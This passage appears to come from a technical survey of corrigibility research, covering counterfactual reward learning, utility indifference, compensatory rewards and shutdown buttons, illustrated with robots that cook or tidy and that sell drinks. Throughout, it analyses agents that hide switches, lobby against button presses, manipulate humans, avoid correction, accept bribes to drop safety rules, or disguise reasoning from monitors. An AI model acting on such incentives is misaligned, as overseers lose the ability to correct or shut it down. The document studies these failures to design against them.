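| They answer independently | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 2.45 | Asks the mother and obeys | 5.0 |
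| They agree, either way equally likely | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 5.2 | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 |

In the first case, both agents know what the mother would say. That is enough for the counterfactual agent, which takes one step north for 10 − 0.1 = 9.9. For the standard agent, R_B becomes certain only if her answer is in its history, and going straight to the money would give an expected reward of ½ × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. It therefore walks two squares to the mother, two squares back and one north, for 10 − 0.5 = 9.5. The detour lowers its reward by 0.4 under R_B and would do the same under R_D, so the trained agent sacrifices reward with certainty.

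In the second case the standard agent doesn't ask either parent. If it asked, its best option would be to visit the father, learn that it should be a doctor, and fetch the stethoscope, for a total of 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. If it doesn't ask, it still values the money at half of 10, so it takes the money for a nominal 5 − 0.1 = 4.9. But the mother would have said "doctor", so the money is really worth nothing and the agent gets only the turn's penalty of −0.1. The cake-or-death agent likewise avoids asking when it can already predict the answer.

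With independent parents, the standard agent asks the father, who is nearer. It reaches him and then a goal in three turns, for an expected reward of ½ × 9.7 + ½ × 0.7 = 5.2. But the mother agrees with him only half the time, so the agent's true reward is 9.7 a quarter of the time, 0.7 a quarter of the time and −0.3 the rest, which averages 2.45. Taking the money without asking anyone would have given it an average true reward of 4.9, twice as much. The counterfactual agent makes the longer trip to the mother, for an expected reward of ½ × 9.5 + ½ × 0.5 = 5.0. This is only 0.1 better than not asking, which may be why the agents learned slowly in this setup.

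When the parents agree, the counterfactual agent also goes to the father, although its default policy would have taken it to the mother. It does this because he is closer and his answer reveals what she would have said. The default policy determines what the agent has to find out, but the agent can choose how to find it out.

The counterfactual agent's true scores are better partly because "true" means what the mother says and its default policy is to ask her. Had Armstrong and colleagues taken the father's word as the truth, the result with independent parents would reverse. The standard agent would truly earn 5.2, and the counterfactual agent would earn ¼ × 9.5 + ¼ × 0.5 − ½ × 0.5 = 2.25. The experiments are better evidence about the standard agent than for the remedy. An ordinary learning algorithm found the pointless trip, the refusal to ask and the convenient parent without being programmed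 to cheat. But the agents never had to predict a real person, since in each setup they already knew which answers were possible and how likely each one was.

### Choosing the default policy

"Never switched on" often gives no answer when used as the default, although the third envelope makes it look like the natural choice. Few people would write a reward function for an agent that nobody had turned on, or set the switch on a robot that was off. If the human leaves the switch alone, the old rule keeps the probability of each job at one half, and the robot cooks every day without learning anything. The same would happen on the grid if the default were to walk straight into a wall. Each function would have probability one half in every environment, and the agent would always take the money, even when both parents would have said "doctor".

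So the default policy has to get an answer from the person without influencing it. The policy doesn't have to do the job well, because the agent never has to carry it out. In *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) describe a drink-serving robot whose default policy is to ask every customer for identification, and they admit that this would be far from ideal as a real policy.

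In the discussion under *Reward function learning*, Armstrong suggests a more ambitious default, an agent that tries only to learn what people want and has no stake in the answer, though he says the challenge is to define one. He also explains why seeking information isn't harmless in itself. If some series of questions would lead a person to conclude that they want a lobotomy and a life of drugged pleasure, an agent looking for informative questions has a reason to find that series. If the default were an agent that seeks information in this way, the real agent could predict where the questions lead and act on the result without anyone being asked them.

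Kanwal and Tran (2026) collect evidence in *Constructive Alignment* that people partly form their preferences while being asked about them. In one classic experiment, people liked a medical treatment better when they heard its results as survival rates than when they heard the same results as death rates. So even if the agent means well, the question of what the human would have said has no definite answer until the default policy specifies exactly how the agent would have asked.

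The default policy also determines which facts the person would have known. Suppose the default robot says nothing, and the human comes in meaning to choose "tidy". The real robot mentions the fish that will spoil by tonight, and the human chooses "cook". The real robot can work out that a silent robot would have got "tidy", so it tidies and the fish spoils. It scores 4 points on the measure of true worth, because the human would have chosen "tidy" without interference. The human, who now wants the fish cooked, would reasonably disagree, since the measure counts a useful warning as interference. The designers could instead choose a default robot that mentions both the fish and the guests due at six before it asks, but then they would have to decide in advance everything an honest briefing should include.

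### Predicting an answer that nobody gives

Everitt and colleagues draw two copies of the world, the real one and an imagined one in which the agent follows the safe default. The agent's reward depends on what happens in the real copy, but it is scored by the reward function from the imagined copy, and the agent's real actions can't affect that function. Under some assumptions, for example that the reward function doesn't itself affect the world, the agent's only remaining reason to affect the feedback is to make it more informative about the imagined copy's reward function.

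That incentive can still cause trouble. Their example is an agent that forcefully interrogates the user. The tidy-or-cook robot has the same incentive. When the human is an hour late, knowing the answer at the start is worth half a point, so the robot may gain by reading the human's messages or repeatedly phoning them at work.

Everitt and colleagues see one advantage of this method over treating the person's real wishes as a hidden fact and their feedback as evidence about it. In that approach, the designers have to specify how wishes produce feedback, and the agent can't correct their specification from data because it never observes the wishes. It can observe what people do with a switch and learn to predict it, provided they would behave the same way in the imagined world as in the real one. The calculations can take a lot of computation, since the agent has to model two worlds.

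The prediction also has to be accurate, and the agent may stop collecting the data that would improve it. Suppose asking takes six minutes of the shift and the robot is 95% sure the human would say "cook". Four hours of cooking without asking are worth 0.95 × 12 = 11.4 points. Asking first leaves 3.9 hours at an expected 2.9 points per hour, or 11.31, so the robot doesn't ask. If its estimate is right, that is also better for the human. But if the human would choose "cook" only 80% of the time, asking is better, at 10.14 points against 9.6. Because the robot never asks, it doesn't get the answers that would show its mistake.

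Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tested a prediction of this kind on simulated people. The items a recommender system chooses to show a user can change what the user likes. They used a recommender that shows items at random as the default, then trained another on the sum of three scores. These scores rated the items a user picked by the user's current preferences, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have had under the random recommender.

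A recommender trained by reinforcement learning on users' current preferences alone scored 7.49 by those preferences and −1.09 by the preferences users would have had under the default. It had shifted users toward tastes that were easier to satisfy. When the other two scores were added to its training, the figures were 5.28 and 4.57, so users engaged somewhat less, but with things they would have liked anyway.

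These figures came from training on the simulated users directly. Designers of a real system would have to train on a model of their users, so Carroll and colleagues also built one from 7,500 records of past interactions and trained new recommenders on it. The model estimated a total of 15.15 for the recommender that took all three scores into account, close to the correct 15.52. For the recommender that maximised current preferences alone, it estimated 7.17, more than twice the correct 3.36. The model still ranked the two correctly, but its error was much larger for the recommender that manipulated its users, where designers most need accuracy.

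Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that real users are more complicated than the simulated ones, and that they set up the simulation so that manipulation would be rewarded. Users' tastes also drifted under the random recommender, in the opposite direction from where the trained recommenders pushed them, so it wasn't neutral either.

### When the human wants to change course

A robot that follows what the human would have said may have to ignore what the human actually says. Armstrong and O'Rourke acknowledge that the method is no use if people are meant to control the agent in the actual world. Everitt and colleagues likewise warn that such an agent may ignore a real update to its reward function if the user would not have made that update under the safe policy.

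Corrections are especially likely to fall into this class because people usually make them in response to something the agent did. Suppose the robot that is rewarded for each dish fills the kitchen with boiled eggs on Monday, and on Tuesday the human objects by setting the switch to "tidy". If the default is a robot that has stood idle since Monday morning, there would have been no eggs to object to. Tuesday's setting is then weak evidence of what the human would have chosen, so the robot keeps boiling eggs.

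The designers could restart the comparison every morning and have the robot follow what the human would choose today if it stood idle from now on. What happened to the eggs would then be in the past in both the real and the hypothetical world, so the correction would work. But on Monday night, a robot that plans a day ahead can foresee Tuesday's comparison. It gains by hiding the vacuum cleaner and leaving ingredients on the counter, because both make the human more likely to choose "cook", so the process is riggable again. Armstrong and colleagues expect any learning process that people can modify while it runs to be riggable.

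Without restarts, the designers have to get the old rule right in advance, because the construction reproduces whatever that rule would have concluded. They also still have to define "asking" and "parent". On the grid, asking a parent only meant entering a square.

To give the user back some control, Everitt and colleagues propose that the agent follow the counterfactual rule but plan as if nobody will ever change that rule. The agent then has no reason to resist a change. If its predictions about the user are wrong, the user can replace the rule with one that reads the current setting of the switch.

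## A robot that hands out wristbands and then sells drinks

If the rule for the robot's reward depends on the current setting of the switch, the human can change the robot's job at any time, but the robot also has a reason to set the switch itself. Indifference methods try to remove that reason while keeping the human's control, by changing the reward so that the agent gains nothing by altering a given event. Armstrong and O'Rourke explain these methods with the drink-serving robot, whose default policy was to ask every customer for identification.

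### Two rewards that work separately

The robot works at a concert venue that may sell alcohol only to adults. At the door it can give each guest a wristband marked "18 and over", withhold one, or ask for ID, which always shows whether the guest is an adult. Half the guests are adults, and two guests in three look like the age group they belong to. Humans then check one guest in a hundred at random. If the robot wrongly gave or withheld a wristband, they correct the mistake and penalize the robot. Later that evening the robot works at the bar.

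The door reward subtracts 1 for each fine and 1 for each guest the robot asks for ID. The bar reward adds 1 for serving somebody with a wristband and subtracts 1 for serving somebody without one.

With only the door reward, the robot behaves well. If a guest looks adult, giving a wristband is wrong with probability ⅓, so the expected penalty is ⅓ × 1/100 = 1/300. Withholding the wristband has an expected penalty of 2/300, and asking for ID loses a full point. The robot therefore gives wristbands to exactly the guests who look adult. With only the bar reward, and somebody else at the door, it serves exactly the guests who have wristbands.

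Adding the two rewards makes the robot do both jobs badly. If it hands out wristbands as before, half the guests get one and buy a drink, so its expected reward is ½ − 1/300 = 149/300 per guest, or about 0.497. If it gives everybody a wristband, humans catch one underage guest in a hundred, which is 1/200 of all guests. The rest buy a drink, so its expected reward is 199/200 − 1/200 = 0.99 per guest.

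If the venue adds a point for each adult served, subtracts a point for each minor served, and includes the fines, the first plan is worth 1/6 per guest. Giving everyone a wristband is worth zero, because the wristbands no longer distinguish anyone. A heavier fine could make the robot ask young-looking guests for ID, but it would have to exceed 249 times the reward for selling a drink. The required fine would change with the reward for a drink or the number of checks.

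### Rewarding something the robot can't change

The robot's reward at the bar depends on the guest's wristband, and the robot controls who gets one. One fix is to use the counterfactual rule with a default policy of asking everybody for ID, which makes the reward depend on whether the guest is an adult. Giving a young-looking guest a wristband then earns the robot no extra reward at the bar and risks a fine.

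With this fix, though, the robot treats the wristband only as evidence of age. So if the staff cut the wristband off an adult who had drunk too much, the robot would keep serving them.

Under the causal counterfactual, the wristband still counts. The robot gains a point for serving an adult whom humans have checked, loses a point for serving a minor they have checked, and gets nothing for serving anyone else. The robot can't affect whom the humans check or how old the guests are.

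At the bar, the robot doesn't know which guests the humans checked unless they fined it, but it can see who has a wristband. A guest with a wristband can't be a checked minor, because the humans would have removed the wristband. The guest may be a checked adult, with probability 2/299 if they looked adult at the door, so the robot can only gain reward by serving them. A guest without a wristband may be a checked minor but can't be a checked adult, so the robot can only lose reward by serving them. The robot therefore serves only the guests with wristbands, as the venue wants.

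At the door, the robot now gains nothing from extra wristbands. A checked adult ends up with a wristband whatever the robot does, and a checked minor ends up without one, so the robot's expected reward at the bar is ½ × 1/100 = 1/200 per guest in every case, and only the fines differ. The table gives the robot's total expected reward per guest, assuming it does its best at the bar.

| What the bar reward depends on | Wristbands for guests who look adult | Wristbands for everybody |
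|---|---|---|
| No bar reward | −0.0033 | −0.0050 |
| The wristband | 0.497 | 0.990 |
| Whether the guest is an adult | 0.167 | 0.163 |
| The age of checked guests only | 0.0017 | 0 |

### Acting as if an event could never happen

The designers can go further and make every part of the reward, including the fee for asking for ID, count only for guests whom humans check. The robot gets the same constant, say zero, for everyone else. Since it can't affect who is checked, it acts as if humans would check every guest. Then giving wristbands to adult-looking guests is worth ½ − ⅓ = 1/6, giving them to everybody is worth ½ − ½ = 0, and asking everybody for ID is worth ½ − 1 = −½.

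The robot's beliefs are still accurate. It assigns a probability of 1% to a check, but its reward makes the other 99% of cases irrelevant to its decisions. In general, if Z is an event the agent can't affect and the reward is a constant c whenever Z happens, the value of a policy is

P(Z) × c + P(not Z) × (value of the policy if Z doesn't happen)

The policy affects only the last factor, so the agent chooses exactly as it would if Z were impossible.

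*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) introduced the idea with a more drastic example. Nobody is sure of an AI's motives, so a person holds a detonator, ready to blow it up. An ordinary AI would have reason to seize the detonator before doing anything suspicious. Armstrong proposes a random event that almost always lets the explosion happen. The designers adjust the AI's values so that, on average, it values outcomes with an explosion as much as those without one. The AI then plans as if the explosives will fail, so it has no reason to disarm them.

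Armstrong prefers a quantum measurement to a coin toss because an AI that could predict the result might have to divide zero by zero when calculating the adjustment. Armstrong later argued against simply making the AI believe that nobody will press the button, because that belief is hard to define and giving false beliefs to a very capable system could have unpredictable effects.

*Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* objects that an agent makes bad decisions if it ignores most of what will really happen. The wristband robot would accept an even bet that humans will check the next guest, although it would lose 99 times in 100, because it ignores the cases in which they don't check.

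The other problem concerns a button that has a tiny chance of failing. The AI plans for the cases in which the button fails. In some of those cases, people press the button, see nothing happen and try to stop the AI with bombs. The AI therefore has a reason to manipulate people beforehand so that they won't try other ways to stop it. The designers could promise not to use bombs, but that is brittle and unrealistic, according to the post.

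### Paying the robot for the human's choice

Another method lets the reward function change and pays the agent for what it loses by the change. If the function changes from R to R′ after history h, the payment is

C = V*(R, h) − V(R′, h)

V*(R, h) is the most reward the agent could still have expected under the old function, and V(R′, h) is what it expects under the new one. Armstrong (2017), in *Indifference and compensatory rewards*, noted that the same difference works for a change of policy. The compensatory reward may be negative. When the wristband robot moves from the door to the bar, the compensatory reward subtracts the point the robot expects from each guest with a wristband. The robot therefore gains nothing by handing out extra wristbands. After the deduction, it still earns a point for serving each of those guests.

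Suppose the tidy-or-cook robot starts with the "cook" function, under which the four-hour shift is worth 12. If the human picks "tidy" at the start, the robot can earn only 4 from the work, so it receives an extra reward of 8 and expects 12 either way. Setting the switch itself would also give it 12. Talking to the human for 80 minutes would leave it with 8, whichever job the human then chose, so it has no reason to set the switch or influence the human. The shift's true value is still 8, because the extra reward does nothing for the household.

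The payment has to shrink as the shift goes on, as the table shows.

| When the human picks "tidy" | Cooking so far | Tidying to come | Payment | Total | Total if the payment were always 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 12 |
| After one hour | 3 | 3 | 6 | 12 | 14 |
| After three hours | 9 | 1 | 2 | 12 | 18 |

With a fixed added reward of 8, the robot would cook until the last minute and then get the human to choose "tidy", for almost 20 points. The correct added reward removes any gain from timing the choice. If the human is an hour late, the robot cooks in the meantime and then obeys. This plan has a true value of 7.5, the same as the best honest plan.

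### The shutdown button

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues studied this kind of payment for an agent with a shutdown button. They call an agent corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it or turn it off. In their model, the agent acts, sees whether the programmers have pressed the button, and acts again. It has one utility function for normal work and another for shutting down, which play the role of reward functions here.

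An agent that values shutting down too little has a reason to deceive the programmers or block the button, and one that values it too much has a reason to get the button pressed, perhaps by doing harm on purpose. Soares and colleagues added a reward so that the agent expects the same value whether or not the button is pressed, and proved that the agent then won't give up anything to change the probability of a press. The agent shuts down when the programmers press the button, and until then it acts exactly like an agent that is certain they won't.

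That certainty can give the agent a reason to arrange its own shutdown after bad luck, which Soares and colleagues call managing the news. Suppose the agent will get 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the unpressed cases average 10. The payment raises the pressed cases to the same average, so the agent expects 10.

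The payment goes wrong because the agent sets it before seeing the coin, as an average over coin tosses. If the agent calculates the payment when somebody presses the button, the coin already shows tails, normal work is worth nothing, and the arm gains nothing. The formula with h calculates the payment at that point, since h includes everything up to the change.

Holtman (2019) also computes the compensating reward when the button is pressed, and tests this method in a simulated car factory in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*. The agent can build ten cars at each step, and gets a reward of 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric one. After six steps, people will press a button that changes the reward for each petrol car to −2. The agent can build one fewer car in a step and use the spare capacity to lobby for a later press. Without the compensating reward, it lobbies whenever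 lobbying has any effect.

Holtman first tried changing the reward for electric cars after the button press. The agent stopped lobbying when that reward was exactly 2, but it lobbied for a later press at 1.5 and an earlier one at 2.5. With a compensating reward, it built petrol cars for six steps and then electric ones, no matter how effective lobbying would have been.

### No reason to keep the switch working

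Compensation removes the incentive to rig the choice, but it also removes the incentive to learn what the human wants. *Learning values versus indifference* shows this on the graph of expected reward against the probability that a reward function is correct. For an indifferent agent the graph is a flat line, so information about the correct function has no value to it. The post considers a compromise that would make the two ends of the graph equal while keeping the gap that rewards learning, but its author couldn't get it to work. Equal hourly rates had that effect in the tidy-or-cook house, and the gap then gave the robot a reason to settle the switch early.

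*A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* explains the neglect with a casino game. A player divides $100 between a red box and a blue box, and a coin toss decides which box the player gets. Before the toss, the attendant tops up the blue box to match the red one. The player puts all the money in the red box, since any put in the blue box would be wasted. For the tidy-or-cook robot, cooking corresponds to the red box and tidying to the blue one.

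Suppose the switch has a loose wire that the robot could fix in one minute. The repair would lose it 0.05 points of cooking, and a working switch is worth nothing to it, so it leaves the wire loose. It would also take the motor out of the vacuum cleaner if that let it cook slightly faster, even though the human may be about to ask for a tidy house. The compensation offsets the loss, because the worse the robot is at tidying, the more it receives for having to tidy.

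Soares and colleagues describe the same failure in an agent that writes software for heavy construction machinery. The agent won't accept the slightest inconvenience to make the machines stop when somebody presses its shutdown button. Armstrong acknowledges that an indifferent agent would sacrifice anything it may value later for a tiny gain now, and might dismantle the button for raw materials. He regards the sacrifice as a necessary, though perhaps undesirable, consequence of indifference, and says designers must combine indifference with more active measures.

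The robot also doesn't help the human choose well. If guests are due at six, it no longer gains by keeping quiet about them, but it gains nothing by mentioning them either, so it won't tell the human if doing so takes any time away from cooking.

Holtman replies that Soares and colleagues found no reason for the agent to preserve its shutdown behaviour partly because their model puts its utility function outside the world, where nothing can damage it. In Holtman's model, the function is inside the world. The agent avoids changes to the function that would make it act differently, because its successor would then score worse by the present function. It also protects the part that applies after the button press, as long as a press is possible. Holtman proves that the agent meets all the conditions Soares and colleagues set, in a large class of non-hostile worlds.

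In a hostile world, somebody can bribe the agent to give up the payment rule. In the simulation, the agent refused four free petrol cars but accepted six, and then went back to lobbying. With a penalty of 10,000 for changing its reward function, the bribe had to be 5,006 cars. But Holtman warns that a large penalty could make the agent devote too many resources to protecting itself from unlikely accidents such as meteorites, and would make it easy to blackmail.

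*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) instead gives the agent a separate reward of 1 if the button works and 0 if it doesn't, and ranks its safety rewards above the ordinary task. A robot built this way would fix the loose wire before it cooked. It is hard, though, to decide when the robot has checked the button enough. Soares and colleagues had already warned that an agent told to preserve its shutdown behaviour above all else might waste resources checking it again and again. The 2025 paper also proves that an agent can be corrigible without being a net benefit to people, and can be a net benefit without being corrigible.

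### Keeping the balance exact

The compensating reward has to be based on the agent's own expectations. Suppose the designers set it at 8 points because they think the robot earns 3 points an hour by cooking, but the robot has found a way to earn 5. The robot then expects 20 points from "cook" and 4 + 8 = 12 from "tidy", so it again has a reason to set the switch to "cook". If it expects only 2 points an hour, "cook" is worth 8 and "tidy" is worth 12, so it has a reason to set the switch to "tidy". Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore say that all their methods should use the agent's own probabilities, even where these are wrong.

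This means trusting the agent with part of its own control system, which Armstrong considered potentially dangerous. Armstrong and O'Rourke add that an agent could delete its payment rule without expecting to gain or lose anything. They suggest deducting slightly less than the full value of the new reward function, so the agent has a small reason to keep the rule.

The designers also have to define exactly which event triggers the compensating reward. If the reward depends on the switch, the robot is indifferent only to the switch. A human who pulled the robot's plug because dinner was burning would stop the cooking without triggering the reward, so the robot would have a reason to guard the plug.

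Even when the compensating reward is the right size and tied to the right event, a side effect can end the agent's indifference. Holtman let the factory agent press or disable its own button. The agent left the button alone when doing either cut production in that step by 1%, but always did one or the other when it raised production by 1%. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) notes that such a gain could plausibly come from reusing the button's parts or computing power. It adds that nothing determines what a perfectly indifferent agent will do. Holtman proposes building the button so that tampering with it always leaves the agent worse off.

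Compensation can also fail when other agents are involved. In Armstrong's *Indifference* (2019), two self-driving cars train for a race on an icy track, and a human remotely brakes any car that skids. Each car receives a compensating reward when the human brakes it, so it doesn't learn to avoid ice. But each car learns to force the other onto the ice, because it is then likely to win. If a car has a 40% chance of winning and could make victory certain by forcing its rival onto the ice, the remedy is to deduct 0.6 from its reward when the human brakes the rival. A commenter objected that the designers would have to know a lot about every agent involved, and that a new agent could make the scheme fail.

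*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) avoids calculating a reward to give the robot for each change. The method first lets the tidy-or-cook robot refuse a change to "tidy" without penalty. Cooking for the whole shift and refusing any change is worth 12, while spending ten minutes hiding the switch first reduces that to 11.5. As soon as the robot chooses a plan, it receives what that plan would be worth if it refused all changes, plus a small bonus if it accepts them. Its best choice is to start cooking, leave the switch alone and accept the human's decision.

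The robot considers only this immediate reward, so its choice isn't affected by the fact that accepting "tidy" will end its cooking. Hudson proved that the method makes almost any goal corrigible without reducing performance, and tested it in simple grid worlds, where standard training produced agents that resisted shutdown. In language models, describing the transformed goal in the prompt greatly reduced how often they disguised their reasoning to keep a monitor from shutting them down. Like Holtman's method, Hudson's still requires that blocking a change leave the agent at least slightly worse off, and whether the agent keeps the human well informed still depends on the original goal.

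## An agent that judges the future by its present estimate

The tidy-or-cook robot scores its work by what it believes at the end of the shift, so it gains by changing what it will believe. Compensatory rewards cancel that gain one change at a time. A simpler remedy is to have the agent choose each action using its current estimate of the reward function, and update that estimate only after seeing the result.

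### Acting first and updating afterwards

A reader of *Why we want unbiased learning processes* proposed this remedy with an example. Suppose the designers arrange the rewards so that asking a person before doing something always scores two points more than doing it unasked. If the agent gives somebody heroin without asking, it sees a look of ecstasy and concludes that giving heroin is worth 5 and asking first is worth 7. If it asks, the person says no, and it concludes that giving heroin is worth −1 and asking first is worth 1. Asking scores higher under either conclusion, but the agent compares the 5 it expects from not asking with the 1 it expects from asking, so it gives the heroin without asking.

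An agent that used its current estimate would ask. If the two conclusions are equally likely beforehand, asking is worth ½ × 7 + ½ × 1 = 4, and giving is worth ½ × 5 + ½ × (−1) = 2.

Armstrong replied that the main problem is that the estimate depends on the agent's actions. If the robot knocks the switch to "cook" while dusting, it cooks for the rest of the shift, as certain of its task as if the human had chosen cooking. This is a fair objection to the estimate, but it doesn't show that the robot has any reason to knock the switch. The reader had already granted that such an agent might have a riggable learning process and still be safe.

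In the discussion under *Reward function learning*, the commenter who thought that a system need not forecast how its questions will change people wanted to build this separation into the design. One part would learn values from situations labelled with how much a person values them. The other would plan using the current best guess about those values. The commenter compared this to Netflix, which can't base its recommendations on someone's Blockbuster rentals unless it has Blockbuster's records. The learning part would also learn that people want to be able to modify the system, so a system acting on its best guess would let them.

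Armstrong answered that a starting belief plus a rule for updating it is just another learning process, which isn't guaranteed to be uninfluenceable or good. There is also no settled fact about people's preferences for it to learn. The commenter conceded that the scheme fails if the system becomes confident of something badly wrong, because it then acts on that belief and has little reason to check it.

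Neither exchange settles what an agent does if it uses its present estimate and looks several steps ahead. Such an agent may foresee that its estimate will change and that it will then behave differently.

### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues analysed this case with causal influence diagrams, in which squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for its rewards and circles for everything else. An arrow from one thing to another means that the first can directly affect the second. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if a chain of arrows leads from one of its decisions, through that thing, to one of its rewards. Such a chain doesn't guarantee that the agent has a reason, because an arrow shows only that an effect is possible.

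The example is a grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Each turn, the agent scores one number for every diamond in the area and another for every rock. Two squares of the grid hold these numbers, and standing on either square flips its number between −1 and +1. The user wants diamonds, but the numbers start at +1 for rocks and −1 for diamonds. If the agent passes through the user's square, the user corrects both numbers.

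The agent can tamper with the reward function by flipping a number, or with the feedback that would have corrected it by walking around the user. Everitt and colleagues count both as tampering because the user relies on the agent doing neither. Someone who saw only the grid and the scores couldn't tell that either was tampering, because only the user's understanding of the two number squares marks them as a reward function.

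A standard agent has a chain of arrows from its action, through the next turn's reward function, to its reward. Write F_t for the reward function in force at turn t, and s_t for the state of the grid. At turn k the standard agent maximises the expected value of

Σ_{t>k} F_t(s_t)

It therefore sets both numbers to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds alike. The remedy, which Everitt and colleagues trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber's designs for programs that can rewrite their own code, changes one subscript:

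Σ_{t>k} F_k(s_t)

The agent now scores every future state with the reward function it has when it chooses. A later reward function can't directly add to the total score, so the agent gains nothing by changing its function to reward rocks and diamonds equally.

But if the reward function has changed by the next turn, the agent maximises a different sum. It may push rocks into the goal area for a while, then push them out again to make room for diamonds. Everitt and colleagues distinguish agents that take such reversals into account when planning from agents that plan as if the present function will last. *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018), an earlier version of the same work, called these agents "self-corruption aware" and "self-corruption unaware".

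| How the agent plans | What it does about the user and the numbers | What it collects |
|---|---|---|
| By whichever function is in force at each later turn | Sets both numbers to +1 | Rocks and diamonds |
| By its present function, expecting that the function may change | Avoids the user and leaves the numbers alone | Rocks |
| By its present function, as if it will never change | Passes the user and leaves the numbers alone | Diamonds |

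For the agent that foresees changes, a chain of arrows still runs through the next reward function. Its action now affects that function, the function affects what the agent does later, and those later actions affect the states that its present function scores. Judged by its present function, the agent does best to keep that function unchanged. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that capable agents would protect their goals for this reason. In the grid, the agent's present function is mistaken, and the agent keeps it by avoiding the only person who could correct it.

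Both agents that use the present reward function are vulnerable to false information. Either one could leave its reward function unchanged and tape pictures of diamonds over its camera. Everitt and colleagues treat this as a separate kind of tampering and propose rewarding the agent for what it believes about the world instead of what its camera shows.

### When the human wants the setting changed

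Suppose the tidy-or-cook robot follows whichever reward function the switch currently shows, and the human may turn the switch at any time during the four-hour shift. The switch is on "tidy". A standard robot would turn it to "cook" and score 12 points. A robot that judges the future by its present reward function expects 4 points from tidying for the whole shift. If it turned the switch to "cook", it would spend the shift cooking, which is worth nothing under the "tidy" function, so it leaves the switch alone.

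Suppose the robot foresees that the human will choose "cook" after an hour. By its present standard, it will earn 1 point before the change and nothing afterwards, but 4 points if it prevents the change. It would even spend two and a half hours hiding the switch, because tidying for the remaining hour and a half earns 1.5 points. The human wants an hour of tidying and then three of cooking, so obeying is worth 1 + 9 = 10 points to the household, while blocking the human is worth at most 1.

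A robot that doesn't yet know its reward function has the same problem, though it is less obvious. In the earlier version where the first setting holds for the whole shift, the human will be an hour late and each job has probability one half. An hour of cooking then has an expected reward of 1.5, and an hour of tidying has an expected reward of 0.5.

| What the robot does | Value by the odds it holds at the start | True worth |
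|---|---|---|
| Cooks for an hour, then obeys | 4.5 | 7.5 |
| Sets the switch by a coin toss and does that job | 4 | 4 |
| Sets the switch to "cook" and cooks | 6 | 6 |

When the robot judges the future by its present estimate, it no longer gains by tossing a coin. But it still sets the switch to "cook" before the human arrives, because otherwise the human might make it tidy. By its initial odds, three hours of tidying are worth 1.5 and three hours of cooking are worth 4.5, and the robot applies those odds even to a shift in which the human has just said "tidy". Its figures are therefore right for every plan except the one that uses the human's answer.

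Armstrong's careless cake-or-death agent made the same error and refused to ask which view was right. Everitt and Hutter warned in 2016 that an agent that optimised a newly updated estimate at each step would try to avoid learning, so that its later selves would keep goals similar to its own. In the extreme case, it would remove its own ability to learn.

### Planning as if nothing will change

The other kind of agent plans as if it will control all its future actions and always have its present reward function. A robot on "tidy" then plans four hours of tidying and has no reason to hide the switch, since in its plan nobody ever turns it. When the human turns the switch, the robot makes a new plan for cooking. In the example where the human is late, it cooks for an hour and then obeys. This is the best honest plan, and the designers never have to calculate a compensating reward.

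The design still needs two assumptions. The reward function must affect the world only through the agent's actions, and it must score states without referring to which function will be in force later. Both are easy to violate by accident. If the "cook" setting also turns on the kitchen light, a robot on "tidy" may switch itself to "cook" to see the dirty floor. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that changes its function to convince others that it will cooperate. If the agent foresees changes to its function, the design needs a third assumption, that these changes carry no information about what will happen next. Otherwise the agent might alter the function to see how the user reacts.

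Even when these assumptions hold, the robot doesn't prepare for a change that everybody else can see coming. Suppose it mops the kitchen at the end of its first hour, just before the human chooses "cook", and the floor takes an hour to dry. The household loses an hour of cooking, worth 3 points, which the robot could have avoided by mopping the hall instead. Everitt and colleagues note that an agent uncertain about its future reward function may be more careful about such side effects.

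It also has no reason to ask. Suppose the human is in the next room at the start of the shift, the odds are even, and asking takes six minutes. The robot plans as if the answer won't change what it does, so it values the remaining 3.9 hours of cooking at 5.85 if it asks, and the full shift at 6 if it starts at once. It doesn't ask, so the human has to come to the switch unprompted. The shift is worth 6 to the human, but would have been worth 3.9 × 2 = 7.8 if the robot had asked.

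The agent also has no reason to protect the switch by putting it out of reach. If a toddler turns the switch to "cook", the robot cooks. Everitt and colleagues say the choice between the two designs depends on whether it is more important for the agent to guard its reward function against accidents or to let the user change it.

Designers may get the second behaviour from a standard algorithm. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, studied agents whose actions are sometimes overridden, for example by a supervisor who stops a car from leaving the road. Q-learning values each action as if the agent will take the best available action next, even when someone will override it. Langlois and Everitt proved that Q-learning settles on the policy that would be best if nobody ever intervened.

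Evolution strategies, which try out whole policies and keep those with high total reward, instead favour policies that avoid the overrides, for instance by hiding from the supervisor. Sarsa, a relative of Q-learning, ignores the overrides if its updates use the next action that its policy chose, but can learn to avoid them if its updates use the action that replaced it. Armstrong and O'Rourke reached a matching result about compensation, finding that Q-learning needs none for a change of policy, while Sarsa does.

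These results concern overridden actions. Everitt and colleagues suggest, but don't prove, that they also apply to changes in the reward function. The indifference has a drawback here too, since an agent that ignores all modifications to its behaviour won't learn to avoid damaging itself. If the robot burns out its gripper whenever it reaches into the oven, a Q-learning agent keeps planning as if the gripper works.

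### A lever in each work room

So far, somebody else has changed the robot's estimate. Armstrong's *Reward function learning: the value function* (2018) describes a house in which the robot changes the estimate by working. The house is the same six-square grid as before, with two pizzas to the north and mud to the south, but the "cook" lever is now in the room with the pizzas and the "wash" lever in the room with the mud. The robot sets a room's lever by entering the room.

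The robot scores its future using its current probabilities, which start at one half each. Its best plan is to go north and cook, come back through the start, wash the mud and stop. Under the starting probabilities, the chores are worth ½ × (1 + ½) = 0.75, and three turns subtract 0.15, so the plan is worth 0.6.

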